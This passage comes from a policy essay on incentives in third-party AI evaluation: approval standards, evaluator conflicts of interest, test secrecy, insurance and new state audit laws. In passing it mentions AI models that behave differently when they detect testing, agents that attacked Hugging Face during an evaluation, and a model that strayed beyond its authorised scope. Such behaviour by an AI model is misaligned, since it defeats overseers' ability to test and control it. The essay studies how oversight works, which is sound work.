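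If the regulator can instead keep asking for more evidence, it demands more than the minimum, partly because the company pays for the research. The company then expects to take longer to get approval, so it gives up sooner when results are poor. Fewer bad products are approved, but the company abandons more good ones.

The regulator can also commit to a standard before research begins. The best standard is somewhat lower than the one it would insist on in case-by-case negotiation, because the company will continue its research for longer if the standard is lower. Both parties are better off than they would be under negotiation. This supports writing the pass mark into an evaluation contract before testing starts, when neither side knows which result it will have to defend.

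American drug regulation has gone through similar arrangements. Until 1938, companies largely decided when to sell a drug, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it. After a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects in other countries, Congress strengthened the agency again. The FDA can now set standards before trials begin.

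Henry and Ottaviani find that the best arrangement depends on the costs of research and delay. If research costs little and delay loses no value, a commitment by the regulator produces the best outcome. If research costs enough or delay loses enough value, total welfare is higher when the company controls the research, because it abandons fewer good products and those products reach users sooner. AI tests cost little compared with the value of a release, but delay loses a lot of value. However, the analysis assumes that everyone sees the results and that the company can't manipulate them. Where a developer can coach its AI system or hide failed attempts, the case for letting it decide when to stop testing is much weaker.

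Henry and Ottaviani keep the regulator's standard fixed during research. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) lets the standard change and finds that it should sometimes fall. Suppose another round of testing costs 5, and poor results have reduced the developer's chance of reaching the standard to 0.4%. Continuing is worth only 4, so the developer quits. If the regulator lowers the standard until the chance is 0.6%, the developer continues and may still show that the product is good. In McClellan's model, the best standard stays constant until the developer is about to quit, then falls just enough to keep the developer testing. It doesn't rise again if the results improve, so longer research is more likely to end in a mistaken approval.

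McClellan compares this with the FDA's treatment of Alzheimer's drugs. After many of these drugs failed, the agency proposed in 2018 to drop one of its criteria for a successful trial, which encouraged companies to keep trying. Doing the same for AI would mean relaxing the standard for the models with the worst results. In McClellan's model, a company that quits leaves everyone with a payoff of zero, so the main danger of quitting is losing a good product. But an AI developer that stops seeking approval still has the model and can use it internally.

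His analysis of private information is easier to apply. A regulator can offer a fast track with a lower initial standard to companies that claim to be confident in their product. If the evidence falls to a set failure mark, the company may continue, but the standard jumps. A company with private doubts is more likely to reach that mark, so it has a reason to choose the ordinary track. An AI regulator could similarly offer a shorter evaluation to developers that report strong internal results, and require a much longer one as soon as an evaluator finds something that contradicts them.

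### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The screening rule requires the regulator to know the false-pass rate. In a randomised trial, the statistical design fixes the chance that a placebo will appear to work. An AI evaluator can only estimate how often it misses a flaw, for example by searching models with planted flaws. To be 95% confident that its false-pass rate is below 0.005, it would need to search about 600 such models without missing a flaw. The estimate would still apply only to flaws like the planted ones. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do.

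A drug's composition stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may retrain its model, change its instructions, connect it to new tools or remove a safeguard. Each change can introduce a flaw that the original evaluation could not have found. Developers will delay useful repairs if every update needs a full evaluation, but if no update needs one, the licence will soon cover a system that nobody has tested. A contract must therefore define which changes require a new evaluation, but the developer knows most about how large a change is.

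Regulators can also learn about a product after its release. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with experimentation*, combine research before release with continued learning afterwards and the option to withdraw the product if enough bad news arrives. They compare authorisation, withdrawal and liability, and conclude that regulators who use authorisation should be lenient. They would use liability to discourage excessive experimentation when an activity brings others only small benefits, but not when those benefits are large.

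Whether this leniency suits AI depends on how well withdrawal works. Suppose a developer can withdraw a flawed model in time to prevent three quarters of the harm, and then repairs it. The loss from the flaw is then 125 + 40 = 165 instead of 500, so society should accept up to a 24% chance of a flaw, and could release the model in the worked example without a test. The limit remains 8% if anyone can download the model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies, or if the flaw does all its damage before anyone notices.

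Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, consider activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become clear only once they are under way. They identify conditions under which a regulator should promise not to reconsider its approval. Such a promise would be hard to justify for a model that its developer keeps changing, because new evidence may concern a different system from the one the regulator approved.

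### Pressure, avoidance and internal use

When release depends on the result, an unfavourable finding costs the developer more, so the developer has more reason to pressure the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator has just found a flaw. The developer expects to earn 905 if it has to repair the model and submit it again, and 1,000 if the evaluator doesn't report the flaw. The evaluator's silence is therefore worth 95 to the developer, almost twice the bonus of 50 that motivates a thorough search. If nobody knows how to repair the flaw, that silence is worth the full 1,000. The developer can apply pressure by hinting at future work, without offering a bribe.

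An honest evaluator may also hesitate to fail a model if its verdict alone blocks a release worth 1,000. It could instead report the probability of a flaw and let a regulator decide whether that probability is too high. This would reduce the pressure on the evaluator but move some of it to the regulator, which would need its own protection from the developer.

If a contract only forbids release after a failed test, a developer can release the model without testing it. Allowing release only after a pass prevents this. If-then commitments have the same weakness when they apply only once the developer finds a dangerous capability, because weak elicitation can keep the developer from finding one. These commitments need a schedule of tests and a minimum standard for elicitation as well as a list of safeguards.

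Neither wording prevents a developer from using the model internally. Suppose a developer can't repair a flawed model, but the model is worth 200 to the developer for internal research. A ban on release costs the developer 800 and still leaves it free to use the model without any test. Internal use can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, and a condition on public release would not have stopped them. A licence that covers internal use would have to apply earlier, for example when training ends or when the developer first gives the model access to tools.

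### What developers have agreed to

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. METR can criticise those reports, as it did in November, but a critical review does not require Anthropic to stop anything.

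A developer's decision to pause could reasonably depend on its rivals. If it stops while a less careful competitor continues, customers may move to the competitor and society may gain little safety. But this exception excuses developers from pausing when competition is closest, which is also when they are most tempted to cut testing short. Anthropic must judge the size of its own lead, so outsiders would struggle to show that it should have paused.

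A developer's own tests can lead it to hold back a valuable release even when no external condition requires it to. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). However, OpenAI made this choice soon after several incidents with its agents, when another failure would have been especially damaging. It was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so holding back the successor probably cost it less than delaying its only leading model would have.

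The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much is left to the developer's judgement. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated it as its first model at the critical level for hacking. OpenAI began releasing the model the same week, with the strongest hacking abilities restricted. Under the 2024 wording that the Carnegie primer describes, a critical rating would have stopped further development only if it remained critical after safeguards. The release could be consistent with that wording if the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI decides whether they are.

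The companies or the press have published the terms of some evaluator agreements, and none of these makes release depend on the evaluator's finding. Transluce's planned second phase at OpenAI comes closest, because Transluce would learn how test results inform release decisions, but Transluce could not prevent a release.

The companies have not published the full contracts, so a clause of this kind could exist. That seems unlikely, because a developer that had accepted one would have a strong reason to say so. The clause would be the clearest evidence it could offer customers and regulators that an evaluation can change what the developer does.

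## Should an evaluator also repair the system or do other business with its developer?

Some evaluators do more for a developer than evaluate its models. Goodfire helps OpenAI debug the training runs it studies, and Accenture sells services built on the Anthropic models it tests. Economists would call these *combined tasks*, because the party that evaluates a system also repairs it, sells to its developer or otherwise profits from it. An evaluator with a second role can learn more about the system, but it may also have a reason to find too many flaws or too few.

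### One contractor or two

The closest theory is about public works. In *Public-private partnerships versus traditional procurement*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2012) ask whether a government that wants a facility such as a hospital should hire one contractor to build and run it, or a different contractor for each task.

In their model, the builder can work hard on an innovative design, which may make later changes to the service cheaper. The government sees only an imperfect sign of that work, and no contractor can owe it money. If the innovation succeeds, nobody knows at first how cheap the changes will be. The builder can pay to find out early, but whoever runs the hospital will learn the answer later for free. The model therefore assumes that early investigation is pure waste, and a contractor does it only to get a better deal.

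The same structure fits a developer that has found a flaw and needs someone to diagnose its cause and someone to repair it. Suppose an ordinary repair costs $40 million. A careful diagnosis costs the diagnostician $1.5 million and succeeds half the time. When it succeeds, the repair costs either $20 million or $30 million, with equal probability.

If the developer hires separate firms to diagnose and repair the system, the repairer doesn't know its cost when it signs, so it accepts its average cost of 25. A successful diagnosis saves the developer 15, or 7.5 on average. But the developer must pay the diagnostician a bonus for signs of careful work, and the bonus must be larger when those signs are less reliable.

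If one firm does both jobs, it can spend 1 after a successful diagnosis to learn whether the repair will cost 20 or 30. The developer must then offer 30, because the firm would refuse a lower offer if the repair cost 30. The firm gains 10 half the time, which leaves it an average of 4 after paying for the information. It expects to earn 2 from a careful diagnosis that costs 1.5, so it works carefully without a bonus. The developer saves 10 half the time, or 5 on average.

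| How often the sign of effort is right | Bonus a separate diagnostician needs | Developer's net saving with two firms | Developer's net saving with one firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.9 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 71% | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 7.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Hoppe and Schmitz prove the general version of this pattern. The government does better with one contractor when effort is hard to judge and early information is easy to gather, and with two when effort is easy to judge. A single contractor gathers more information but uses it against the government. A government that also cares about its contractors' profits has more reason to hire two, because it is less bothered by paying a bonus and more concerned about wasted investigation.

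Combining the tasks is less attractive if the payer cannot see whether the contractor has investigated. In the example, this has the same effect on the firm as doubling the price of the information, which leaves it only just willing to diagnose carefully. The developer will also sometimes offer 25 to a firm that knows the repair will cost it 30, so the repair will not happen. In a later paper, Schmitz lets the government pay to learn the contractor's costs, but only in a partnership. This access can strengthen or weaken the case for a partnership.

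Hoppe, Kusterer and Schmitz, in *Public-Private Partnerships versus Traditional Procurement*, tested part of the theory in a laboratory experiment. A single contractor did have stronger incentives to invest in cutting costs. Such investments can make the service better or worse, which matters for AI because the cheapest repair may hide a flaw from the test without fixing it.

An AI evaluator's effort is hard to judge, so the theory gives some support to combining diagnosis and repair. But the theory's assumption that early information is useless fits AI poorly. A developer that learns early that a flaw is deep can retrain the model instead of patching it, or change the launch date.

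### When the investigation has value

Lewis and Sappington (1997), in *Information Management in Incentive Problems*, study an agent that gathers valuable early information for planning and then chooses how hard to work at reducing costs. The payer cannot observe that effort. To get both jobs done well, the payer has to offer contracts with extreme payoffs. Some make the agent's pay extremely sensitive to its costs, while others have the payer share much of the cost.

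These distortions disappear if the payer can give planning and production to different agents. The payer then gets the outcome it most wants, except that it loses *economies of scope*, the savings from having one party do both jobs. These savings could be large in AI, because a repairer that did not find the flaw must get security clearance, learn how the developer's systems work and reproduce the flaw before it can start.

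In *Optimal Task Design*, Khalil, Kim and Shin (2006) assume that the payer cannot observe the outcome of planning. They find that partly combining planning with implementation encourages planning best, because that is when information is worth most to the planner. The threat of giving implementation to a second agent can therefore make the first agent plan more carefully. The payer may also choose a larger project than it would if it could observe everything, because a larger project makes planning more worthwhile.

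An AI contract could give the evaluator a chance at the repair work without guaranteeing it. The evaluator would hand over a diagnosis that another firm could use, and the developer would be free to hire that firm.

The choice between hiring one firm and two also depends on whether a good diagnosis makes repair work more effective. Schmitz's *Should a Principal Hire One Agent or Two Agents* concludes that the payer should hire one agent for both tasks if success in the first makes effort in the second less effective, and two agents if it makes that effort more effective. A clear diagnosis usually makes repair work more effective, so this result favours separate firms for evaluation and repair.

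A payer must offer a larger bonus when hard work makes less difference. Suppose careful repair work costs 5 and the developer pays a bonus if the repair succeeds. After a clear diagnosis, careful work succeeds 90% of the time and careless work 30%, so the bonus must be 8.3 to make careful work worthwhile, and a careful repairer earns an average profit of 2.5. After a vague diagnosis, careful work succeeds only 50% of the time and careless work still 30%, so the bonus must be 25 and the average profit is 7.5. A firm that does both jobs would therefore earn 5 more on the repair by leaving the diagnosis vague. In Hoppe and Schmitz's model, the firm earns more after a good diagnosis, which is why they can reach the opposite conclusion.

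*Relying on the Agent in Charge of Production for Project Evaluation* gives a simpler test. In its model, a payer chooses between a safe project and a risky one, and relies on the producer to report a private signal of whether the risky one will be profitable. Having the producer also evaluate the project costs the payer nothing extra if a signal in favour of the risky project is good news for the producer, but it is costly if such a signal is bad news for the producer.

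By analogy, a developer should ask whether the evaluator's other income rises or falls when it reports a flaw. A firm that sells repairs gains from reporting one, while a firm that sells products built on the model may lose income.

### Overstated flaws and excused repairs

The analogy understates the risk of letting an evaluator do repairs, because an evaluator can also report flaws that do not exist. In the worked example, an evaluator searches thoroughly only if finding a flaw is worth 50 to it. Suppose the evaluator also gets the repair job, charging 40 for work that costs it 30. Its profit of 10 replaces part of the bonus, so the developer can reduce the bonus from 50 to 40.

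If the evaluator finds nothing, however, it can report a harmless oddity and then bill 40 for a repair that needs no work. If the people who verify claims again accept one false claim in ten, a false claim is worth 8 on average, compared with 5 when the evaluator earned only a bonus of 50. The penalty for a rejected claim must therefore rise from about 5.6 to about 8.9 to make false claims unprofitable.

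Once an evaluator has repaired a system, its interest in finding flaws reverses, because finding another would mean admitting that its own work had failed. Suppose that repairs fail one time in ten. Without a new test, releasing the repaired model has an expected harm of 50, which exceeds the loss of 40 from a further delay. A thorough search by another evaluator costs 5, and if it finds nothing, the chance of a remaining flaw falls to 2.2% and the expected harm to 11. If the repairer tests its own work and always reports success, the chance stays at 10% and the developer should not release the model.

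This can happen even when the repairer is honest. If it has misunderstood the cause of a flaw, it will probably design both the repair and the new test around that mistake. A contract can let one firm find and repair a flaw as long as another firm verifies the flaw before the repair and tests the model afterwards.

### Accenture and Anthropic

Accenture has a sales role in addition to evaluating Anthropic's models, including their alignment and safeguards. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already ran a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025, when Anthropic chose Accenture as an evaluator in September 2026.

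Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) treats Accenture's commercial experience as a qualification. Accenture helps businesses and governments in many industries deploy AI, and Anthropic says that what Accenture knows about how organisations use AI informs its approach to safety. Anthropic also says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its own responsibility for its models. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive. Anthropic expects leading developers to use several evaluators at once, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

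The arrangement conflicts with the evaluators' open letter, which opposes other significant business between embedded evaluators and developers. The letter also rules out evaluators that AI developers own or govern, and any payment that depends on the findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A joint business group looks like significant business, although neither company has published how much the group earns.

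Anthropic later published its own, looser standard. It wrote in October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business. But a large company can still care about one profitable partnership, and the managers who run it may care a great deal.

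Selling services built on the model could either raise or lower Accenture's effort as an evaluator. Suppose finding a flaw is worth 50 to an evaluator that also sells such services. A published flaw would cost it 15 in sales, while a missed flaw that surfaces after release would cost it 60. If a missed flaw has an even chance of surfacing, finding it early is worth 50 − 15 + 30 = 65, so the evaluator has more reason to search than one with no sales to lose. If the chance is one in ten, finding the flaw is worth only 41, and the evaluator chooses the cursory search. The sales business strengthens the incentive to search only when a missed flaw has more than a one-in-four chance of surfacing.

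Accenture should therefore be most reliable on faults that its own clients would notice, such as an agent that deletes a customer's records. Its incentives are weaker when a model helps a stranger make a weapon or misbehaves only inside Anthropic, because clients may never connect the harm with the product they bought. Guaranteeing Accenture's access to future models would not fix this, because reporting a fault would still lose it sales even if Anthropic never retaliated.

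The Straits Times reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned the independence of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Personal ties like these may bias an evaluator, but they don't give it income that it would lose by reporting a flaw.

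Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation. Hugging Face's business is hosting models from many developers, including some of Anthropic's competitors, so it might have a reason to judge Anthropic too harshly. A rule that covers only business with the evaluated developer would not address this.

### Goodfire and OpenAI

Goodfire's work comes closer to repair. According to the announcement thezvi quotes, OpenAI's own researchers will use Goodfire's findings to make their models safer.

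OpenAI's reason is good. Someone who watches a training run from inside can report a fault immediately and help correct it before the model is finished. A public report months later would come too late for that. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help in understanding how models work, but writes that the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI should not count as independent evaluation in the same sense as METR's or Apollo's work. If Goodfire finds a fault and OpenAI corrects it, OpenAI has a safer model, but the public may never learn that the fault existed or whether the correction worked. Goodfire also sells the tools it uses, and published successes advertise them, so it has a commercial reason to present them as more reliable than they are. Nothing in the announcements suggests that it has done so.

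OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire adds a further incentive, even though Goodfire is said to have refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The size of the incentive depends on the premium, the amount by which an offer exceeds what the owners think the company is worth alone. If the premium were $1 billion, raising the chance of a future sale by five percentage points would be worth $50 million to the owners, as much as the whole bonus that makes a thorough search worthwhile in the worked example.

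The refusal is some evidence that the owners are not trying to sell, but they could change their minds if the company ran short of money. A contract could prevent the problem by forbidding a developer from buying its evaluator for, say, two years after their work together ends. Investors in a small evaluator would dislike this clause, because a sale to a developer may be their best chance of a large return.

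### What the ban on consulting by auditors achieved

Financial auditors faced the same problem on a larger scale. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in 2001 after admitting that it had misstated its accounts for years.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars the auditor of a public company from selling it many other services, including bookkeeping, valuations, outsourced internal auditing and the design of financial information systems. Auditors may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it in advance. The Act also bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

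Studies from around the time of the Act disagree about whether selling other services to audit clients had harmed audits. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found signs of harm. Companies that bought more of these services from their auditors more often just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, and they made larger discretionary adjustments to their earnings. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) showed that the finding about adjustments depended on how researchers measured them.

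Two other studies looked at outcomes that are harder to dispute. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between fees for other services and whether auditors warned that financially distressed clients might fail. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found no consistent link between companies later having to correct their accounts and the fees they paid their auditors for designing information systems or for internal auditing, both of which Congress had banned. Corrections were less common at companies that paid their auditors more for tax services, possibly because the tax work taught the auditors something useful, but more common at companies that paid more for miscellaneous other services.

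Future sales may matter more than current ones. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality among clients that later bought more non-audit services from their auditors, but only before the Act. This fits the idea that an auditor is most lenient when it hopes to win new business. In 2005 and 2006, the American audit regulator restricted some of the tax services that auditors could still sell to their clients, but this seems to have achieved less. Lennox (2016), in *Did the PCAOB's Restrictions on Auditors' Tax Services Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors then sold less tax work to their clients but audit quality did not improve.

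None of these studies is as convincing as the Gujarat experiment, because companies chose how much to buy from their auditors. A company with complicated accounts may both buy more advice and make more mistakes. Researchers comparing audits before and after 2002 also cannot easily tell which change improved them, because the same Act introduced inspections of audit firms and made executives certify their companies' accounts.

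The null results suggest that selling a client other services does less harm than one might expect when the auditor can face lawsuits and inspections. AI evaluators are less exposed to both, so the results give only weak reassurance about Accenture. They are stronger evidence against banning every second role, because the finding on tax services suggests that some other work improves an audit. For AI, a narrower ban could cover repairs that the evaluator will later test and sales that would fall if it reported a flaw.

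### Who may see the tests

Helping a developer repair a model can also reveal the evaluator's tests. An engineer fixing a failure will want to know which question the model failed and how the evaluator scored the answer. Once the developer has the questions, it can train later models on them, deliberately or by accident.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat this as one side of a *mutual privacy problem*, which arises when each party needs information that the other wants to keep private.

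Developers want to protect the model's weights, design, training data and methods, and the details of its safeguards. Evaluators may need several of these. They may also want the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which can make results more precise without running the test many times. But researchers have shown that outsiders can infer parts of a model's design from these probabilities, so developers have a reason to hide them too.

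Evaluators have their own secrets. Besides questions that a developer could train on, they may hold questions about hacking or weapons that would be dangerous if they leaked. Even a description of the scoring method can help a developer train for the score. These secrets are hard to keep when an evaluator has to send every question through the developer's computers, where the developer could record it. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the version that its makers keep fully hidden.

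Leaked test questions can make a good test much less useful. In the worked example, a thorough search misses 20% of flawed models, and a model that passes has a 4.8% chance of being flawed. If the developer trains on leaked questions and the search then misses 60% of flawed models, that chance rises to 13%, which is too high to justify release.

Secrecy can also disadvantage the evaluator, because a developer might submit one version of its model for testing and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would let outsiders check that the tested and sold versions match without learning anything about the model. They also explore cryptography and special hardware as ways to run a private test on a private model. They find that existing methods mostly protect the developer and rarely consider the evaluator's privacy.

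Embedded evaluation makes this imbalance worse. METR's team at Anthropic works on Anthropic's hardware, so it can see more of Anthropic's systems, but Anthropic may be able to see more of METR's methods. A contract should therefore specify what the developer may record of the evaluator's work, who may read those records, and whether anyone may use them for training.

### FrontierMath

Disputes can arise when a developer also pays for the test, as happened with FrontierMath. The research institute Epoch AI published this set of new and very difficult mathematics problems, written by dozens of mathematicians, in November 2024. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project.

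Many of the mathematicians had not known this when they wrote their problems. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, but outsiders could not check whether it did.

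Epoch then clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. For Tier 4, a harder collection that followed later in 2025, Epoch held out 20 of the 50 problems.

A held-out set gives outsiders a check that does not rely on trust. If a model does much better on problems its developer has seen than on held-out ones, the developer may have trained on the problems it saw. But a small set can detect only a large difference. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between 50 held-out problems and the other 250. A developer that has the held-out questions could also prepare for them by hiring mathematicians to solve them.

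In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, which scored about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch used a newer set of problems, so the result does not show that OpenAI cheated. Because of such differences, relying parties need to know which version of a model was tested and on which version of the test.

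Without OpenAI's money, Epoch might have produced fewer benchmark problems or none. The contract's worst terms were the secrecy about funding and the lack of a held-out set from the start, and Epoch could have avoided both and still taken the money.

### How licence terms affect new tests

Rights in a test also determine whether anyone will pay to create the next one. According to the theory of ownership that the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published in 1986, an asset's owner has more reason to invest in it because the owner can refuse to let others use it and so gets a larger share of what it later earns.

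Suppose a new test costs an evaluator 12 to develop, and each use earns it 3 above the running cost. Four developers each have two models to test before the test goes out of date. If a developer sees the questions after its first model is tested, the test becomes worthless for its second.

| Terms | Paid uses | Evaluator's income | Profit after development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator owns the test and keeps it secret | 8 | 24 | 12 |
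| Evaluator owns it, but each developer sees it after the first use | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| One developer owns it and bars the others, but does not see the questions | 2 | 6 | −6 |
| One developer owns it, bars the others and sees the questions after the first use | 1 | 3 | −9 |

Under the last two arrangements, the evaluator will not create the test unless the developer pays part of the cost in advance, as OpenAI did for FrontierMath by commissioning the problems. The developer then chooses which tests are created, and it may have little interest in paying for one that its next model is likely to fail.

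An evaluator could instead charge developers to see the questions. In the example, each time a developer sees them, the evaluator loses one later use worth 3. With a fee of 3, the evaluator earns as much as it would from a secret test, and a developer asks for the questions only when they are worth at least 3 to it for repairs.

Strong ownership also has a drawback. An evaluator that still earns 3 each time it runs an old test has little reason to spend 12 on a replacement, even if models have learned to pass the old test without becoming safer. A licence can set an expiry date, after which the evaluator must either replace the test or show that it still distinguishes flawed models from sound ones.

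### Insurers that test what they insure

A second role can also improve an evaluator's incentives if it means the evaluator loses money by missing a flaw. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer founded in 1866, built its business on inspecting the boilers it insured, so it could have to pay a claim if it missed a crack.

Some firms now do something similar for AI. The German company Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 for AI systems that perform worse than promised, and it examines a system before insuring it. Armilla, a Canadian company that began by testing models, started selling AI liability insurance in 2025 and assesses the systems it covers. The American start-up AIUC sells insurance for AI agents together with a safety standard, and it has the agents tested against that standard.

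In the worked example, a customer bears 50 of the harm from a flawed model. Suppose an insurer covers all of that harm and can insist on a repair before the policy begins. A thorough search raises the overall chance of finding a flaw by 0.1, which saves the insurer 5 in claims and costs it 5, so the insurer is just willing to search thoroughly. If the policy covers only half of the customer's loss, the thorough search saves the insurer only 2.5, so it chooses the cursory one.

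Society gains much more from that search. Each additional flaw found prevents 500 in harm but causes a delay that costs 40, so the search is worth 46 on average before subtracting its price. The insurer gains 5 of that 46 because its policy excludes harm to people other than the customer. For example, an insurer that covers a business chatbot's errors has little reason to find out whether the underlying model could help someone start an epidemic.

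It also matters which firm carries the risk. Armilla sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, and those insurers pay the claims. Such a seller may lose future business if its assessments prove careless, but it doesn't bear the whole loss directly. Insurers often pass part of their own risk to reinsurers. An insurer that covered a loss of 50 and passed on 80% of it would save only 1 by searching thoroughly. A party relying on an insurer's tests should ask how much of the loss the insurer keeps.

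Insurers have one advantage over other evaluators because they can learn from claims which flaws they missed. An insurer with thousands of similar customers can use claims to improve its tests, much as Hartford Steam Boiler could learn from boilers that burst. This works for failures that are common and moderately expensive. But an insurer has no claims to learn from for a catastrophe that has never happened, and the first claim could be larger than it can pay.

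## What changes when the law requires the evaluation?

People who rely on an evaluation rarely sign the contract for it, but a legislature can set some of the terms on their behalf. In 2026 Illinois, California and New York completed laws that deal with outside evaluators of AI, but only the Illinois law requires a developer to hire one.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It covers *large frontier developers*, companies that train the most advanced models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Their central duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), is to hire an independent third party every year to audit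 their compliance. The audits begin in 2028.

Under Illinois's audit requirements, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must have suitable experience and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. In return, it gets access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). This is a stronger right than most evaluators have negotiated, and it covers unredacted material, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

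The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a *frontier AI framework*, a document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. The auditor's access is broader than its task, which is to report whether the developer has substantially complied, not whether its models are safe.

Suppose a developer's framework commits it only to the cursory search from the worked example. The auditor can truthfully confirm that the developer kept its promise, even though a clean result from that search does not justify release. The rule also gives the developer a reason to promise less, because each additional promise is another it could break.

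The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. The state has no explicit right to an unredacted copy, but a court or investigator may later be able to obtain one.

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, opposed the audit. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argues that no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods exist for such audits, although companies face penalties of up to $3 million from January 2028. It also objects that terms such as "meaningful human oversight" are too vague to measure. The objection has some force, because AEF-1, the voluntary standard described earlier, covers the conditions of an evaluation but not how much risk is acceptable. But an auditor doesn't need to settle that question to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, and a legal deadline gives auditors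 a reason to develop standards sooner.

### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed two related bills on 9 September 2026. Neither makes a developer undergo an audit.

SB 813 (signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates a state designation for expert auditors, called *independent verification organizations*. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply, what qualifies them, and when they lose the designation. Grounds for losing it include conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and false statements in audit reports. Designated auditors must report changes in their funding to the agency and the legislature every year. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

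The developer may pay a designated auditor at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the results. This stops a developer from paying for a passing result. It also rules out a bonus for each verified flaw, which was one of the few forms of pay in the worked example that rewarded a thorough search.

Fear of losing the designation would have to give the auditor the same incentive to search thoroughly. In the example, a thorough search lowers the chance of missing a flaw by 0.1 and costs the auditor $5 million. If every missed flaw led to the loss of the designation, the designation would have to be worth at least $50 million to make the thorough search worthwhile. If only one in ten missed flaws did, it would have to be worth at least $500 million. The agency could lower these figures by testing auditors with planted flaws, because it would then catch careless work more often.

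The other bill, AB 1405, applies to anyone who sells or conducts a *covered AI audit*. From 2029 these auditors must register with the state, which will publish their details and accept complaints about them. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text, which bars an auditor from accepting a job if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count. A relationship as large as Accenture's joint group with Anthropic might count, but the law sets no threshold.

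AB 1405 also forbids auditors to evaluate their own work. They must suggest corrections for each deficiency where appropriate, but a firm that designs or builds a correction cannot then audit it. The protection against job offers is weaker. An earlier draft barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after an audit, but the signed version bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they take part in the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

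The auditor gives its report to the audited company. The report must disclose any important gaps in evidence or access, such as records the developer withheld. The public doesn't receive the report or a list of the auditor's clients. The registry therefore doesn't solve the problem of ratings shopping, because a relying party still can't tell how many auditors a developer hired.

Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A draft of SB 813 had defined it as a check on whether the AI system itself met minimum safety, reliability or security requirements (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). SecureBio's tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would fit the draft definition better than the new one.

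### New York requires disclosure without an audit

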